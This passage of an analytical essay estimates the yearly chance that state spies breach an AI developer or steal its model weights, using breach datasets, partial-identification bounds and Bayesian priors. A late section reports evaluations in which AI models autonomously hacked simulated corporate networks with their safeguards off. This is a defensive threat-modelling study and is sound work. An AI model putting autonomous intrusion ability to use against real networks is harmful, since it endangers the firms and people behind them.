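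*B* ≤ *E* + (*c* ÷ *e*) × *C*

Even if *B* equals the true total, *E* + *C*, the product is a lower bound only when *e* is no larger than *c*, that is, when espionage breaches are no more likely than other breaches to enter the dataset.

The table applies this to an invented sector where *E* is 2% and *C* is 10%, so the true total is 12% and the true espionage share is 16.7%. One dataset comes mostly from insurers and the other mostly from national security agencies.

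| | Insurers' dataset | Agencies' dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recording probability, espionage (*e*) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Recording probability, other breaches (*c*) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Recorded espionage breaches per firm-year | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Recorded other breaches per firm-year | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Recorded espionage share | 6.3% | 28.6% |
| Share × the same dataset's breach rate | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Share × the true total of 12% | 0.75% | 3.4% |

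Multiplying each dataset's espionage share by its own breach rate gives a figure below the true 2%. If the true total breach rate is used instead, the insurers' share gives 0.75%, which is still too low, but the agencies' share gives 3.4%. An analyst who used the agencies' share with the true breach rate would therefore overstate the risk by 70% while believing the figure was cautious.

The usual calculation also uses the chance of at least one breach instead of the average number of breaches. This makes the product slightly smaller, so a valid lower bound remains valid.

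### Which breaches enter a dataset

Whether *e* is smaller than *c* depends on who supplies the records. In an appendix to Verizon's 2026 report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue lists what has to happen before a breach appears in the data. The attack has to succeed, someone has to notice it, it has to meet the entry rules, and a contributor has to have the details. To affect the espionage share, it also needs a known motive. A recording probability is the product of the chances of the steps after the attack succeeds. These invented chances would give roughly the recording probabilities of the insurers' dataset:

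| Step | Espionage breach | Other breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices it | 50% | 90% |
| A contributor has the details | 60% | 75% |
| It meets the entry rules | 90% | 95% |
| Someone codes the motive | 75% | 95% |
| Recording probability | 20% | 61% |

Several practices tend to lower espionage's share of recorded breaches. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to their victims and often to the public. Laws on personal data make firms disclose stolen customer records but seldom stolen research. The Cyentia Institute acknowledges that its data underrepresent events that have no immediate visible impact or trigger no disclosure law, and much espionage fits that description.

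Verizon's entry rules probably lower *e* as well. Each edition includes only incidents from its own 12 months, so an intrusion discovered years later, as NXP's was, misses the edition for the year it began. Each incident also needs at least one known type of action, such as hacking or malware. An incident might not qualify if the firm learns from an intelligence agency that its files are abroad but never finds out how they got there.

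Other sources overrepresent espionage. Verizon's contributors include the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and the European Union's computer emergency team, which deal more with state-sponsored groups than with small-time fraud. A reporting rule that applied only to firms with defence secrets would have the same effect. Relying on the news also does, because journalists write about state-sponsored groups but few would report a stolen password at a town council. In the Cyentia Institute's analysis of 2024 incidents collected by the monitoring service Feedly, the three groups behind the most public-sector incidents were GhostEmperor, Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, all of which security researchers link to China.

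Accidents also lower *c*, because they have no motive and Verizon therefore leaves them out of the total it uses to calculate its espionage share. If 3 of the 10 percentage points in *C* were accidents, *c* could be at most 0.7, even with perfect reporting of everything else.

The mix of firms can also reverse the expected result. In the next invented example, spies are harder to catch than criminals at both large and small firms, yet espionage breaches are more likely overall than other breaches to enter the dataset.

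| | Large firms | Small firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Espionage breaches in a year | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that one is recorded | 40% | 5% | 36.5% |
| Other breaches in a year | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Chance that one is recorded | 60% | 10% | 20% |

On average, the dataset would contain 7.3 espionage breaches and 20 others, so espionage's share would be 26.7%. Multiplying that share by the true total breach rate of 12% gives an estimated espionage rate of 3.2%, well above the true rate of 2%. The estimate is too high because spies mostly attack large firms, which keep better records. Spies' stealth therefore doesn't guarantee a lower bound, even if it makes espionage underrepresented at every firm.

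The direction of the bias in Verizon's data is hard to tell because the contributors include both insurers and counter-intelligence bodies, and the balance between them changes from year to year.

### The choice of year

The Information sector's espionage share rose from 14% in Verizon's 2024 edition to 36% in the 2025 edition. The ratio of recorded espionage to other recorded breaches, which equals (*e* ÷ *c*) × (*E* ÷ *C*), therefore rose from 0.16 to 0.56, a factor of about 3.5. If the true mix of breaches stayed the same, *e* ÷ *c* must have risen by that factor, and the change in Verizon's contributors could account for some of the rise.

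This makes the higher share harder to defend. Even with the correct total breach rate, the 2025 share gives a lower bound only if espionage breaches were no more likely than others to enter that edition. If that was so, and the mix of breaches did not change between editions, other breaches must have been at least 3.5 times as likely as espionage breaches to enter the 2024 edition. That is possible, but an analyst would need some evidence for it.

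The best choice of year depends on how the analyst calculates the figure. If it is a direct count of espionage breaches per firm-year, better recording only brings it closer to the true rate, so the highest year gives the most useful bound (if the true rate is steady and the counts are large). If it is an espionage share multiplied by a breach rate from another source, the year with the highest share is most likely to overestimate the true rate. Either bound describes the past and applies to next year only if spying has not declined.

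### False attribution and sampling error

So far every breach coded as espionage has really been espionage. Suppose instead that coders wrongly assign an espionage motive to a fraction *m* of the other recorded breaches. A direct count then gives *eE* + *mcC*, which exceeds *E* when the false cases outnumber the espionage breaches that the records missed:

*mcC* > (1 − *e*) × *E*

In the insurers' dataset, *m* would have to be above 27%, which seems unlikely. But that threshold is much lower when espionage is rarer. If *E* were 0.1% instead of 2%, errors in 1.3% of the other breaches would push the count above the true rate.

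For a planner concerned with spying by governments, some of these errors come from the coding rules, which also count an employee taking files to a competitor as espionage. Errors in the other direction, such as recording a North Korean theft as purely financial, lower *e*, so the bound still holds.

*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski 2003) covers missing outcomes and contaminated outcomes in separate chapters. Here, the missing outcomes are unrecorded breaches and the contaminated outcomes are wrongly coded ones. If espionage breaches are missing, a direct count is too low but still a valid lower bound. Wrongly coded breaches can make the count too high to be a lower bound.

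Sampling error can also raise a figure above the true rate, though the effect is small for large samples. The Information sector's 16% share in 2026 has a 95% interval that starts at about 14%, and using 14% lowers the usual product from 1.3% to 1.2%. The effect is much larger for the chip firms. One confirmed intrusion in 200 firm-years is a rate of 0.5%, but the interval starts at 0.01%, so only 0.01% can serve as a lower bound. An analyst can use 0.5% to describe what happened to those twenty firms in those ten years, but needs the interval to describe an underlying risk that will continue.

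### Manski's bounds

Economists have a general method for problems like this, largely due to Charles Manski, called partial identification. The analyst first works out what the data imply with no assumption about the missing cases, then adds assumptions one at a time and watches the range narrow. The textbook chapter *Partial identification and missing data* (2017) starts from the law of total probability. For breaches it gives

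true share = (share among recorded breaches × fraction recorded) + (share among unrecorded breaches × fraction unrecorded)

The espionage share among unrecorded breaches is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 100%. The lecture slides *Partial Identification* give the example of an analyst who sees sales only for houses on the market, and so must allow that anywhere from none to all of the others would have sold. The range for the share of all houses that would sell is then as wide as the fraction that were not on the market.

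In the invented sector, the insurers' dataset contains 6.4 of the 12 percentage points of breaches, or 53%. The true espionage share could therefore be anywhere from 3.3% to 50%, giving a yearly espionage rate of 0.4% to 6.0%. The lower rate is again *eE*, and calculating it requires no assumption about which breaches go unrecorded, while calculating the upper rate requires knowing the true total.

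An early study of the pandemic faced almost the same problem. Manski and his co-author Francesca Molinari, in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), wanted to know how many people had been infected when only a selected few had taken a test. They assumed "testing monotonicity", meaning that people who took a test were at least as likely to be infected as people who did not. On that assumption, the infection rate among the people who took a test is an upper bound on the rate in the whole population. (It can be higher than the share of positive results, because tests miss some infections.)

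Calling an espionage share a lower bound requires the reverse assumption, that unrecorded breaches are at least as likely to be espionage as recorded ones. This is equivalent to *e* ≤ *c*. The next table shows how this condition affects the range for the yearly rate.

| | Insurers' dataset | Agencies' dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about unrecorded breaches | 0.4% to 6.0% | 1.2% to 9.0% |
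| Unrecorded breaches at least as likely to be espionage | 0.75% to 6.0% | 3.4% to 9.0% |
| True rate | 2% | 2% |

The assumption is true of the insurers' dataset, where it nearly doubles the lower bound, but false of the agencies' dataset, where it produces a range that excludes the true rate. The analyst could not detect this error from the recorded breaches. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as the analyst assumes more.

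There is a middle course between no assumption and a strong one. In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020), Jörg Stoye proposed putting limits on how accurate the tests are and how selectively people take them, because an analyst can do that without assuming anything about the infection rate itself. For breaches, an analyst can put a limit on *e* ÷ *c*. If espionage breaches are at most *k* times as likely as others to enter the dataset, *s* is the recorded share and *B* is the true total breach rate, then

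espionage rate ≥ *B* × *s* ÷ (*s* + *k* × (1 − *s*))

With the agencies' share of 28.6%, a total of 12% and the correct *k* of 2, this gives exactly 2%. The next table applies it to the Information sector, assuming for illustration that IRIS's 8.4% is the true total.

| Limit on *e* ÷ *c* (*k*) | With the 2026 share of 16% | With the 2025 share of 36% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
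| 5 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The formula also works in reverse. If a planner needs the rate to be at least 0.5% to justify a purchase, the purchase stops being justified when *k* exceeds about 3 with the 2026 share, or about 9 with the 2025 share. If only the contributors changed between the two editions, these are the same assumption, since *e* ÷ *c* would have been about three times as high in the 2025 data. Debating whether espionage is three times as likely to be recorded is probably more productive than debating the yearly rate, because people who work with the contributors may know something about the first question.

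*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* concludes that better data would be a more satisfactory remedy than stronger assumptions, and that random testing would help enormously. The equivalent for espionage would be picking firms at random and searching their networks for intruders. The German and British surveys picked firms at random, but they could only capture intrusions the firms already knew about.

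*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) connects the method to decisions, where the danger is acting on a theory that the evidence can't distinguish from competing theories. A planner can sometimes decide despite a wide range. In the example of the $1 billion breach, a measure that costs $1.5 million a year is worth buying across the whole range, from 0.4% to 6.0%. One that costs $10 million is worth buying only if the rate is above 2%, so the range doesn't settle that decision.

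### From the sector to an AI developer

A valid lower bound for a sector applies only to the average firm in it. To apply the bound to an AI developer, an analyst usually assumes that spies breach the developer at least as often as they breach the sector's average firm. The argument for this assumption is that the developer is a more attractive target, since few software publishers or local broadcasters own anything that a foreign government wants as much as model weights.

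Even if an AI developer is a more attractive target than the average firm in its sector, it may be breached less often because it is better defended. Suppose the average firm faces 0.2 state-sponsored attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, so its breach rate is 2% a year. A developer that faces ten times as many attempts, each with one-twentieth of the chance of success, has 2 attempts a year at 0.5% each. Its rate is 1%, half the sector's. The developer's rate is higher than the sector's only if the number of attempts rises by a larger factor than the chance of success falls.

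It is hard to believe that a developer's defences are that much better against serious state operations. Even if every attempt on the average firm succeeded, a developer where attempts are one-twentieth as likely to succeed would have to stop 95% of them. In this example, it would have to stop 99.5%. Assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels suggest that neither is close to that against a capable intelligence service. The figure is easier to reach if every phishing email counts as an attempt, since large companies already block nearly all of them. This evidence makes the transfer assumption plausible, but it is still a judgement, because nobody has measured the two quantities involved.

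The assumption is also stricter than necessary. The lower bound holds if the developer's true rate exceeds the sector's recorded rate, which is far below the sector's true rate when records miss most espionage. For example, a developer with a true rate of 1% is below the sector's true 2% but still above the 0.4% recorded in the insurers' dataset.

Narrowing the comparison class makes a lower bound harder to justify. The estimate for information firms of Anthropic's size was several times higher than for the sector as a whole. Treating it as a lower bound would mean claiming that spies breach an AI developer at least as often as they breach the largest telecoms carriers, which have been targets for years. An analyst who wants a best estimate should use the most similar firms, but firms that are plainly less attractive to spies and no better defended are safer for a lower bound, even though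 they yield a smaller number.

### From any breach to stolen weights

A lower bound on the rate of espionage breaches doesn't give a lower bound on the rate of model weight theft. Every theft of weights by a government is an espionage breach, but most espionage breaches take something else. Even if the rate of espionage breaches is at least 0.4%, the rate of weight theft could still be zero. To get a positive lower bound on weight theft, an analyst would also need a positive lower bound on the chance that an espionage breach ends with stolen weights, and the public record has no confirmed case from which to calculate one.

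Breach data show that spies often leave without a firm's main secrets. In Verizon's 2025 edition, 36% of breaches in the Information sector had an espionage motive, but only 27% involved data coded as "secrets", the category for trade secrets. Even if spies were behind every breach that involved secrets, about a quarter of the espionage breaches took none. This estimate assumes that the two percentages describe the same set of breaches, which is only roughly true. Model weights would be a small part of what counts as a secret.

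The rate of weight theft can't be higher than the rate of all espionage breaches, so any upper limit on the overall rate also applies to weight theft.

### A checklist for calling a figure a lower bound

An analyst can fairly call a figure a lower bound on an AI developer's yearly rate if all of these hold:

1. The espionage share and the breach rate come from the same records, or the figure is a direct count of espionage breaches per firm-year.
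2. The firm-years include firms with no recorded breach.
3. The breach rate leaves out breaches of unknown motive, as the share does.
4. Wrongly attributed cases are probably fewer than missed ones.
5. The figure is the lower end of a confidence interval.
6. The analyst did not pick the year for its result, and has no reason to think that spying has declined since.
7. The developer's own rate is at least as high as the figure.
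8. The figure describes the event that the planner is worried about.

The commonly used product of a DBIR espionage share and an IRIS probability fails this test. For the Information sector in 2026, it is 16% × 8.4%, or 1.3%. The share comes from Verizon's records and the probability from Cyentia's. Cyentia's denominator leaves out firms with no recorded incident. Cyentia also counts system failures and accidental disclosures as incidents, and these have no motive. Correcting the confidence interval or choosing a different year would not fix these problems.

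The 1.3% figure fails the test, but it may not be too high. Suppose that 6% of the firms in the invented sector have a recorded incident each year, and that one firm in four has ever had one. A method like Cyentia's, which leaves the other firms out of the denominator, would give 24%. Multiplying that by the insurers' share gives 1.5%, below the true 2%, while multiplying it by the agencies' share gives 6.9%. Leaving firms out raises the figure and missing incidents lower it, and an analyst can't tell from the product which effect is larger. Risk modelers should therefore treat the product as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

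Verizon's data could support a figure that meets the first three conditions, but it would be too low to use. The 2026 edition contains about 141 breaches in the Information sector with a known espionage motive. If the world had a million information firms (an invented number), the rate would be 0.014% a year, which would justify paying only about $70,000 a year for the measure in the opening example. The rate would be this low because most of those firms would be tiny businesses of little interest to spies.

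The FBI's count of intrusions at military transport contractors supports a lower bound much better. It is a direct count, the Senate committee chose the 79 firms without regard to whether anyone had breached them, and the lower end of the interval is 5%. If the attributions to China were right, 5% a year is a sound lower bound for those contractors in 2012 and 2013. To apply it to an AI developer today, an analyst would have to show that spies breach the developer at least once every 20 years on average. The developers' own record is much too short to show that.

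## Combine the classes into a prior

The 1.3% figure for the Information sector fails as a lower bound, but it can still be the centre of a prior. A lower bound of 1.3% is wrong even if the true rate is 1.2%, whereas a prior spreads probability over many rates, so its average can be some way off without doing much harm. Using the figure this way also doesn't require assuming that espionage is harder to record than other breaches, or that spies breach AI developers more often than the average firm. But the analyst has to state how uncertain the figure is, and make the prior wide enough for the developers' own record to change the estimate.

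### A prior worth 50 firm-years

The simplest prior for a yearly probability is a beta distribution, which behaves like a stock of imaginary observations. The analyst picks its mean *m* and its prior weight *w*, the number of firm-years of direct observation that the borrowed rate is worth. (The Jeffreys prior used earlier is a beta distribution with a mean of 50% and a weight of one firm-year.) If the firms of interest then have *x* events in *n* firm-years,

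estimated yearly probability = (*w* × *m* + *x*) ÷ (*w* + *n*)

With a mean of 1.3% and a weight of 50, the prior is equivalent to 0.65 events in 50 firm-years. Its 90% range is about 0.02% to 4.5%, with a one in eight chance that the rate is above 3%. The five developers' record from 2023 to 2026 adds 20 firm-years, and one event if the Axios attack counts. If it does, the estimate becomes 1.65 ÷ 70, or 2.4%, with a 90% range of about 0.3% to 5.9%.

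The next table repeats the calculation with other weights and with the 3.0% that comes from Verizon's 2025 espionage share.

| Prior mean | Prior weight (firm-years) | Estimate with no events | Estimate with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 10 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| 1.3% | 50 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 1.3% | 200 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 3.0% | 10 | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| 3.0% | 50 | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| 3.0% | 200 | 2.7% | 3.2% |

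At a weight of 10, whether to count the Axios attack matters most. Counting it multiplies the estimate by almost nine if the prior mean is 1.3%. At a weight of 200, counting it raises the estimate by less than half, while raising the prior mean from 1.3% to 3.0% roughly doubles the estimate. At a weight of 50, counting the attack multiplies the 1.3% estimate by 2.5, and then raising the prior mean to 3.0% multiplies the result by another 1.5.

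A clean record doesn't help settle a disagreement about the class, because with no events, two priors of equal weight give estimates in the same ratio as their means, however many years pass. The Information figures defended earlier ran from 0.25% to 7.5%, a thirtyfold range. At a weight of 50, 20 clean firm-years would leave that ratio unchanged. One event in those 20 firm-years would narrow it to about fourfold (1.6% to 6.8%).

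A low weight can also imply a strong belief that few planners would accept if they chose the weight to express ignorance. For example, a beta prior with a mean of 1.3% and a weight of 10 is concentrated near zero. It gives the rate an even chance of being below 0.03%, or less than one event in 3,000 years.

So the weight needs to be justified as much as the mean does. Insurers and medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because both have to combine a small record with a larger one that doesn't quite match.

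### Bühlmann credibility

An insurer setting a customer's premium has the customer's own claims and the average for similar customers. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann proposed in 1967 to take a weighted average of the two, choosing the weight that minimises the mean squared error, as *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025) explains:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × class rate, where *Z* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *K*)

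The actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) defines *K* as the average year-to-year variance in a customer's results, divided by the variance between customers' true averages. In its worked example, *K* is 2.89, so five years of claims give a *Z* of 0.63.

For yes-or-no events with a beta prior, *K* is the prior weight. With *K* at 50 and 20 firm-years, *Z* is 0.29, and 0.29 × 5% + 0.71 × 1.3% gives 2.4% again. Bühlmann's definition adds a way to choose the number. If firms' true rates have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

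*K* = (*m* × (1 − *m*) − *s*²) ÷ *s*²

| Standard deviation of true rates, with a mean of 1.3% | *K* in firm-years |
|---|---|
| 0.65% (half the mean) | About 300 |
| 1.3% (equal to the mean) | About 75 |
| 2.6% (twice the mean) | About 18 |

A planner who chooses a weight of 200 is therefore assuming that spies breach information firms at fairly similar rates. That is hard to believe, because the sector includes both telecoms carriers and local publishers. Weights between about 20 and 75 seem easier to defend, though no one has measured how much the rates vary.

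The formula assumes that the firm is a random member of its class and that one *K* suits every member. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, tested the second assumption on the loss records of 96 American commercial motor insurers, using a later version of the formula that allows for size. When he estimated *K* separately for small, medium and large insurers, the values differed about ninetyfold. The shared *K* gave a typical small insurer's own record a weight of 0.16, whereas the *K* for small insurers would have given it 0.85. An AI developer's own record could also get too little weight if the *K* came mostly from firms that spies ignore.

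Morris also points out that the class average can be wrong for whole groups of members, and that the standard derivation assumes the firm's record and the class rate are independent. They may not be independent here, because Anthropic contributes data to Verizon, so an incident at an AI developer could appear in both Verizon's sector data and the developers' own count.

The calculation above also pools five developers as if they shared one rate, but Bühlmann's formula applies more naturally to a single firm. With *K* at 50, OpenAI's four firm-years and one event give a rate of 3.1%, and each of the other four developers gets 1.2%. OpenAI discloses more than most, so part of that gap is probably due to differences in disclosure.

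### The power prior

Medical researchers often want to add patients from an old trial to a new one without trusting them fully. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior for this in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data (how probable those data are at each possible rate) to a power *a*₀ between 0 and 1:

prior(*p*) ∝ likelihood(*p* | old data)^*a*₀ × starting prior(*p*)

At *a*₀ = 0 the old data have no influence, and at *a*₀ = 1 each old observation counts as much as a new one. For breach counts, this means multiplying both the breaches and the firm-years by *a*₀. Suppose a sector had 130 espionage breaches in 10,000 firm-years (invented numbers that give 1.3%). With *a*₀ at 0.005, they count as 0.65 breaches in 50 firm-years, and the estimate is again about 2.4% if the starting prior adds almost nothing. At full weight the estimate would be 131 ÷ 10,020, or 1.3%,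 and the AI developers' own record would hardly affect it.

*From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the prior's weight as about *a*₀ times the size of the old dataset. This is hard to apply to the usual 1.3%, which is Verizon's share multiplied by Cyentia's probability and so has no number of firm-years. The method suits direct counts better, such as the FBI's nine intrusions in 79 firm-years. With several datasets, each can have its own discount, and *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes versions in which these discounts share information.

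How large should *a*₀ be? Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the value that best predicts the new data. For a single rate it is

*a*₀ = 1 ÷ (2*N*₀*D* + 1)

where *N*₀ is the size of the old dataset and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the old and new probabilities are. As the old dataset grows, the weight worth borrowing approaches a ceiling of 1 ÷ (2*D*). For a sector rate of 1.3%, the ceiling depends on the developers' true rate as follows:

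| True rate at AI developers | Most firm-years worth borrowing |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 350 |
| 3% | About 80 |
| 5% | About 25 |
| 11% | About 7 |

A planner doesn't know the true rate but can still use the table to check for overconfidence. Anyone who gives the sector rate a weight of 200 implicitly expects the developers' rate to be within a percentage point or so of it. Reznik also found that being wrong about *a*₀ by a factor of two reduces accuracy only slightly, so a rough guess is enough. But the formula is a large-sample result for cases where the new data far outnumber the borrowed observations, and 20 firm-years of new data are too few for that.

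Twenty firm-years of data give almost no information about *a*₀: the probability of one event in 20 is 20% at a rate of 1.3% and 34% at a rate of 3%. For large samples, *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Ibrahim, 2023) proves that, in a broad family of models, the estimated *a*₀ converges to zero if the two datasets differ at all, and does not converge to one even when they match perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) also concludes that complete pooling is impossible. Reznik thinks convergence to zero is correct, because a tiny fraction of a huge dataset can still be worth 80 firm-years. He considers only the failure to reach one a real loss.

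### A hierarchical model

Both methods start from one class. A hierarchical model uses several, and treats each class's rate as a draw from a common distribution. One simple version is

ln(*p*ⱼ) ~ Normal(*μ*, *τ*²)

where *p*ⱼ is the rate in class *j*, *μ* is the typical rate on a logarithmic scale and *τ* measures how much classes differ. The analyst estimates *μ* and *τ* from the known classes, then treats the AI developers as one more draw. If the classes differ a lot, the prior for the developers is wide, and their own record counts for more. *ANPP* (2024) notes that Chen and Ibrahim worked out the link between this spread and the power prior's discount in 2006.

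A rough version of the prior needs only four rates: 1.3% for information, 0.4% for professional services, 1.0% for chip firms (counting ASML) and 11% for defence contractors. Their typical rate is 1.5%, and one standard deviation is a factor of four in either direction, so about two-thirds of the prior lies between 0.4% and 6.3%. The estimate for AI developers is then 3.7% given one event in 20 firm-years, or 1.5% given none.

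The model assumes that, before looking at the data, the analyst has no reason to expect the developers to be at one end of the range. That is doubtful, since the reason for studying them is that governments want what they have. A model with a term for the value of a firm's secrets would be better, but four classes are too few to estimate that term.

Four classes also give very little information about *τ*. Without the defence contractors, the typical rate falls to 0.8% and one standard deviation shrinks to a factor of 1.9, which would make a rate of 11% practically impossible. Chen and colleagues advise giving the assumptions about this spread the most attention, because they largely determine the amount of borrowing between classes. Here the spread also includes differences in record-keeping, such as the one between the FBI's count and the public reports on chip firms.

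### Mixing classes instead of picking one

A planner who can't decide whether an AI developer is more like a software firm or a defence contractor can use a mixture prior, which gives each class its own beta distribution and a probability of being the right comparison. A single beta prior centred on 1.3% with a weight of 50 gives only about a 1 in 800 chance that the rate is above 11%, the rate that the FBI's figures imply for contractors. That chance seems far too low.

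The evidence then updates two things. Each class's rate moves as before, and the probabilities shift towards the classes that predicted the record better:

new probability of a class ∝ old probability × chance of the developers' record under that class

The starting probabilities below are one judgement among many, and every class has a weight of 50.

| Class | Prior mean | Starting probability | Probability after one event | Probability after no events |
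|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.3% | 60% | 55% | 71% |
| Semiconductor firms | 1.0% | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Defence contractors | 11% | 20% | 30% | 4% |
| Mixture's estimate | 3.2% | | 4.4% | 1.2% |

Averaging the three rates into a single beta prior with a mean of 3.2% would give an estimate of 3.7% after one event and 2.3% after none. The mixture's estimate changes more with the data because a record with no events is good evidence against the contractor rate, and a single beta prior can't reduce the weight on that rate separately.

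The probability given to the contractors affects the estimate more than the choice between Verizon's 2025 and 2026 editions does. With one event, the estimate is 2.9% if that probability starts at 5% and 6.0% if it starts at 40%. People who disagree about the risk to AI developers could usefully argue about this probability, since it depends on whether foreign governments treat the developers as military targets or as ordinary software companies.

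Chen and colleagues describe a related method that mixes the borrowed prior with a vague one, in case none of the old data are relevant. It works well when the new data are plentiful, but the vague prior needs to be chosen carefully when events are this rare. Giving a Jeffreys prior 10% of the weight would raise the starting estimate from 3.2% to 7.9%, because the Jeffreys prior has a mean of 50%. Observing one event in 20 firm-years would then lower the estimate to 4.5%. A vague prior capped at, say, 20% a year would avoid the problem.

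Mixing doesn't correct an error that all the classes share. If every dataset misses most espionage, so will the mixture.

### Adjusting for time

Every rate in these calculations describes the past, and attackers' tools have changed a great deal since. Verizon's 2026 edition covers incidents only to late 2025, with a midpoint around May 2025. Verizon mentions the growing effect of AI on finding and exploiting software flaws "so far in 2026", which is after the period its data covers.

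In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December, the institute had built a much harder network, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into this network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

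If an attack of that kind costs $50, a breach rate from a period when it needed a team of specialists may well be out of date. But the test measured what the models could do, not how often spies breach companies. The models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, though experts had still not seen a matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later,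 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, none of which used a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

A reasonable adjustment is to assume that spies now breach firms twice as often as in mid-2025, with a range from no change to five times as often. These are judgements, for the following reasons:

- The low end of 1 allows for defenders using the same tools, and for intelligence agencies that already had skilled hackers and so gain less than criminals do. The NCSC also thinks AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).
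- The middle value of 2 is close to what the testing company Irregular found when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 15% to 30% on medium hacking challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones.
- The high end of 5 is slightly above the largest gain in the same tests, from 14% to 63% on easy challenges. It would also fit a doubling of attempts combined with a doubling of success. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

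Some measures would suggest a much larger factor. The institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, task length would have grown about sixteenfold between May 2025 and December 2026. But it is a poor substitute for a breach rate, because spies still have to choose a target, avoid detection and use what they steal.

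The analyst can apply the factor by dividing the old firm-years by it. If spies breach firms twice as often now, 50 firm-years under the old conditions should contain as many breaches as 25 under the new ones. The developers' own 15 firm-years from before 2026 should be divided in the same way. The calculation below treats their five from 2026 as current, which is generous because the strongest models appeared late in the year.

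| Factor | Borrowed firm-years | Developers' firm-years | Estimate with no events | Estimate with one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 25 | 12.5 | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 3.6% | 9.2% |

Time therefore matters about as much as anything else in the prior. If a planner gives the three factors probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, the estimate with one event is a little under 5%. This is higher than the middle row because the high factor raises the average by more than the low one reduces it. SaferAI handles AI's effect on attackers similarly, with a most likely value and a range for each input, which Murray and colleagues combine by simulation. The factor should cover only what has changed since the end of Verizon's data.

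Besides giving old data less weight, the analyst has to judge which way the rate has moved. Morris down-weighted older years and found that recent experience was the best guide for large insurers, while smaller ones gained from averaging several years. Down-weighting works when new data can replace the old. Here there are so few new firm-years that giving an old 1.3% rate less weight mostly widens the uncertainty around 1.3%.

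### Common errors and their direction

Some mistakes push the estimate one way, and others only make it look more certain than it is.

| Error | Effect on the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the class after seeing its rate | Towards the answer the analyst wanted | Published figures for information firms alone support anything from 0.25% to 7.5% |
| Counting size twice | Too high | Taking 3.3% for an information firm of Anthropic's size, then multiplying by the German panel's 2.4 for large workplaces, gives 7.9% |
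| Counting the sector twice | Too high | Multiplying the Information sector's 1.3% by the German panel's 1.8 for information firms gives 2.3% |
| Using an espionage share as a rate | Usually far too high | Reading 16% of breaches as a 16% yearly chance is 12 times the usual product |
| Adding an event that the prior doesn't cover | Too high | The Axios attack gave access but no confirmed theft; without it, 2.4% becomes 0.9% |
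| Using the same incident in the prior and the record | Too high | A developer's breach enters Verizon's data and then counts again as its own |
| Ignoring a rise in spying since the data ended | Too low | A doubling since 2025 would turn 2.4% into 4.4% |
| False precision | No fixed direction, but the range is too narrow | A weight of 200 puts 90% of the prior between 0.3% and 2.8%, when changing Verizon's edition moves its mean from 1.3% to 3.0% |

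Choosing the class late is the hardest of these for a reader to detect, because the final calculation looks the same either way. Clinical trials offer a partial remedy. Chen and colleagues note that analysts can specify some priors completely before they see the new trial's results, which helps when a regulator has to review those priors. A planner can't fully do this for an AI developer, because the developer's public record is already known. But the planner can write down the rule for choosing classes before looking up their rates, and can decide now how next year's incidents will count.

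### What a published estimate should disclose

Another analyst should be able to recalculate the estimate and change any assumption they reject. That takes at least the following:

1. The exact event, such as access by a state-sponsored group or confirmed theft of data, and the year the estimate is for.
2. Every reference class the analyst considered, including the rejected ones, and whether the choice came before or after seeing the rates.
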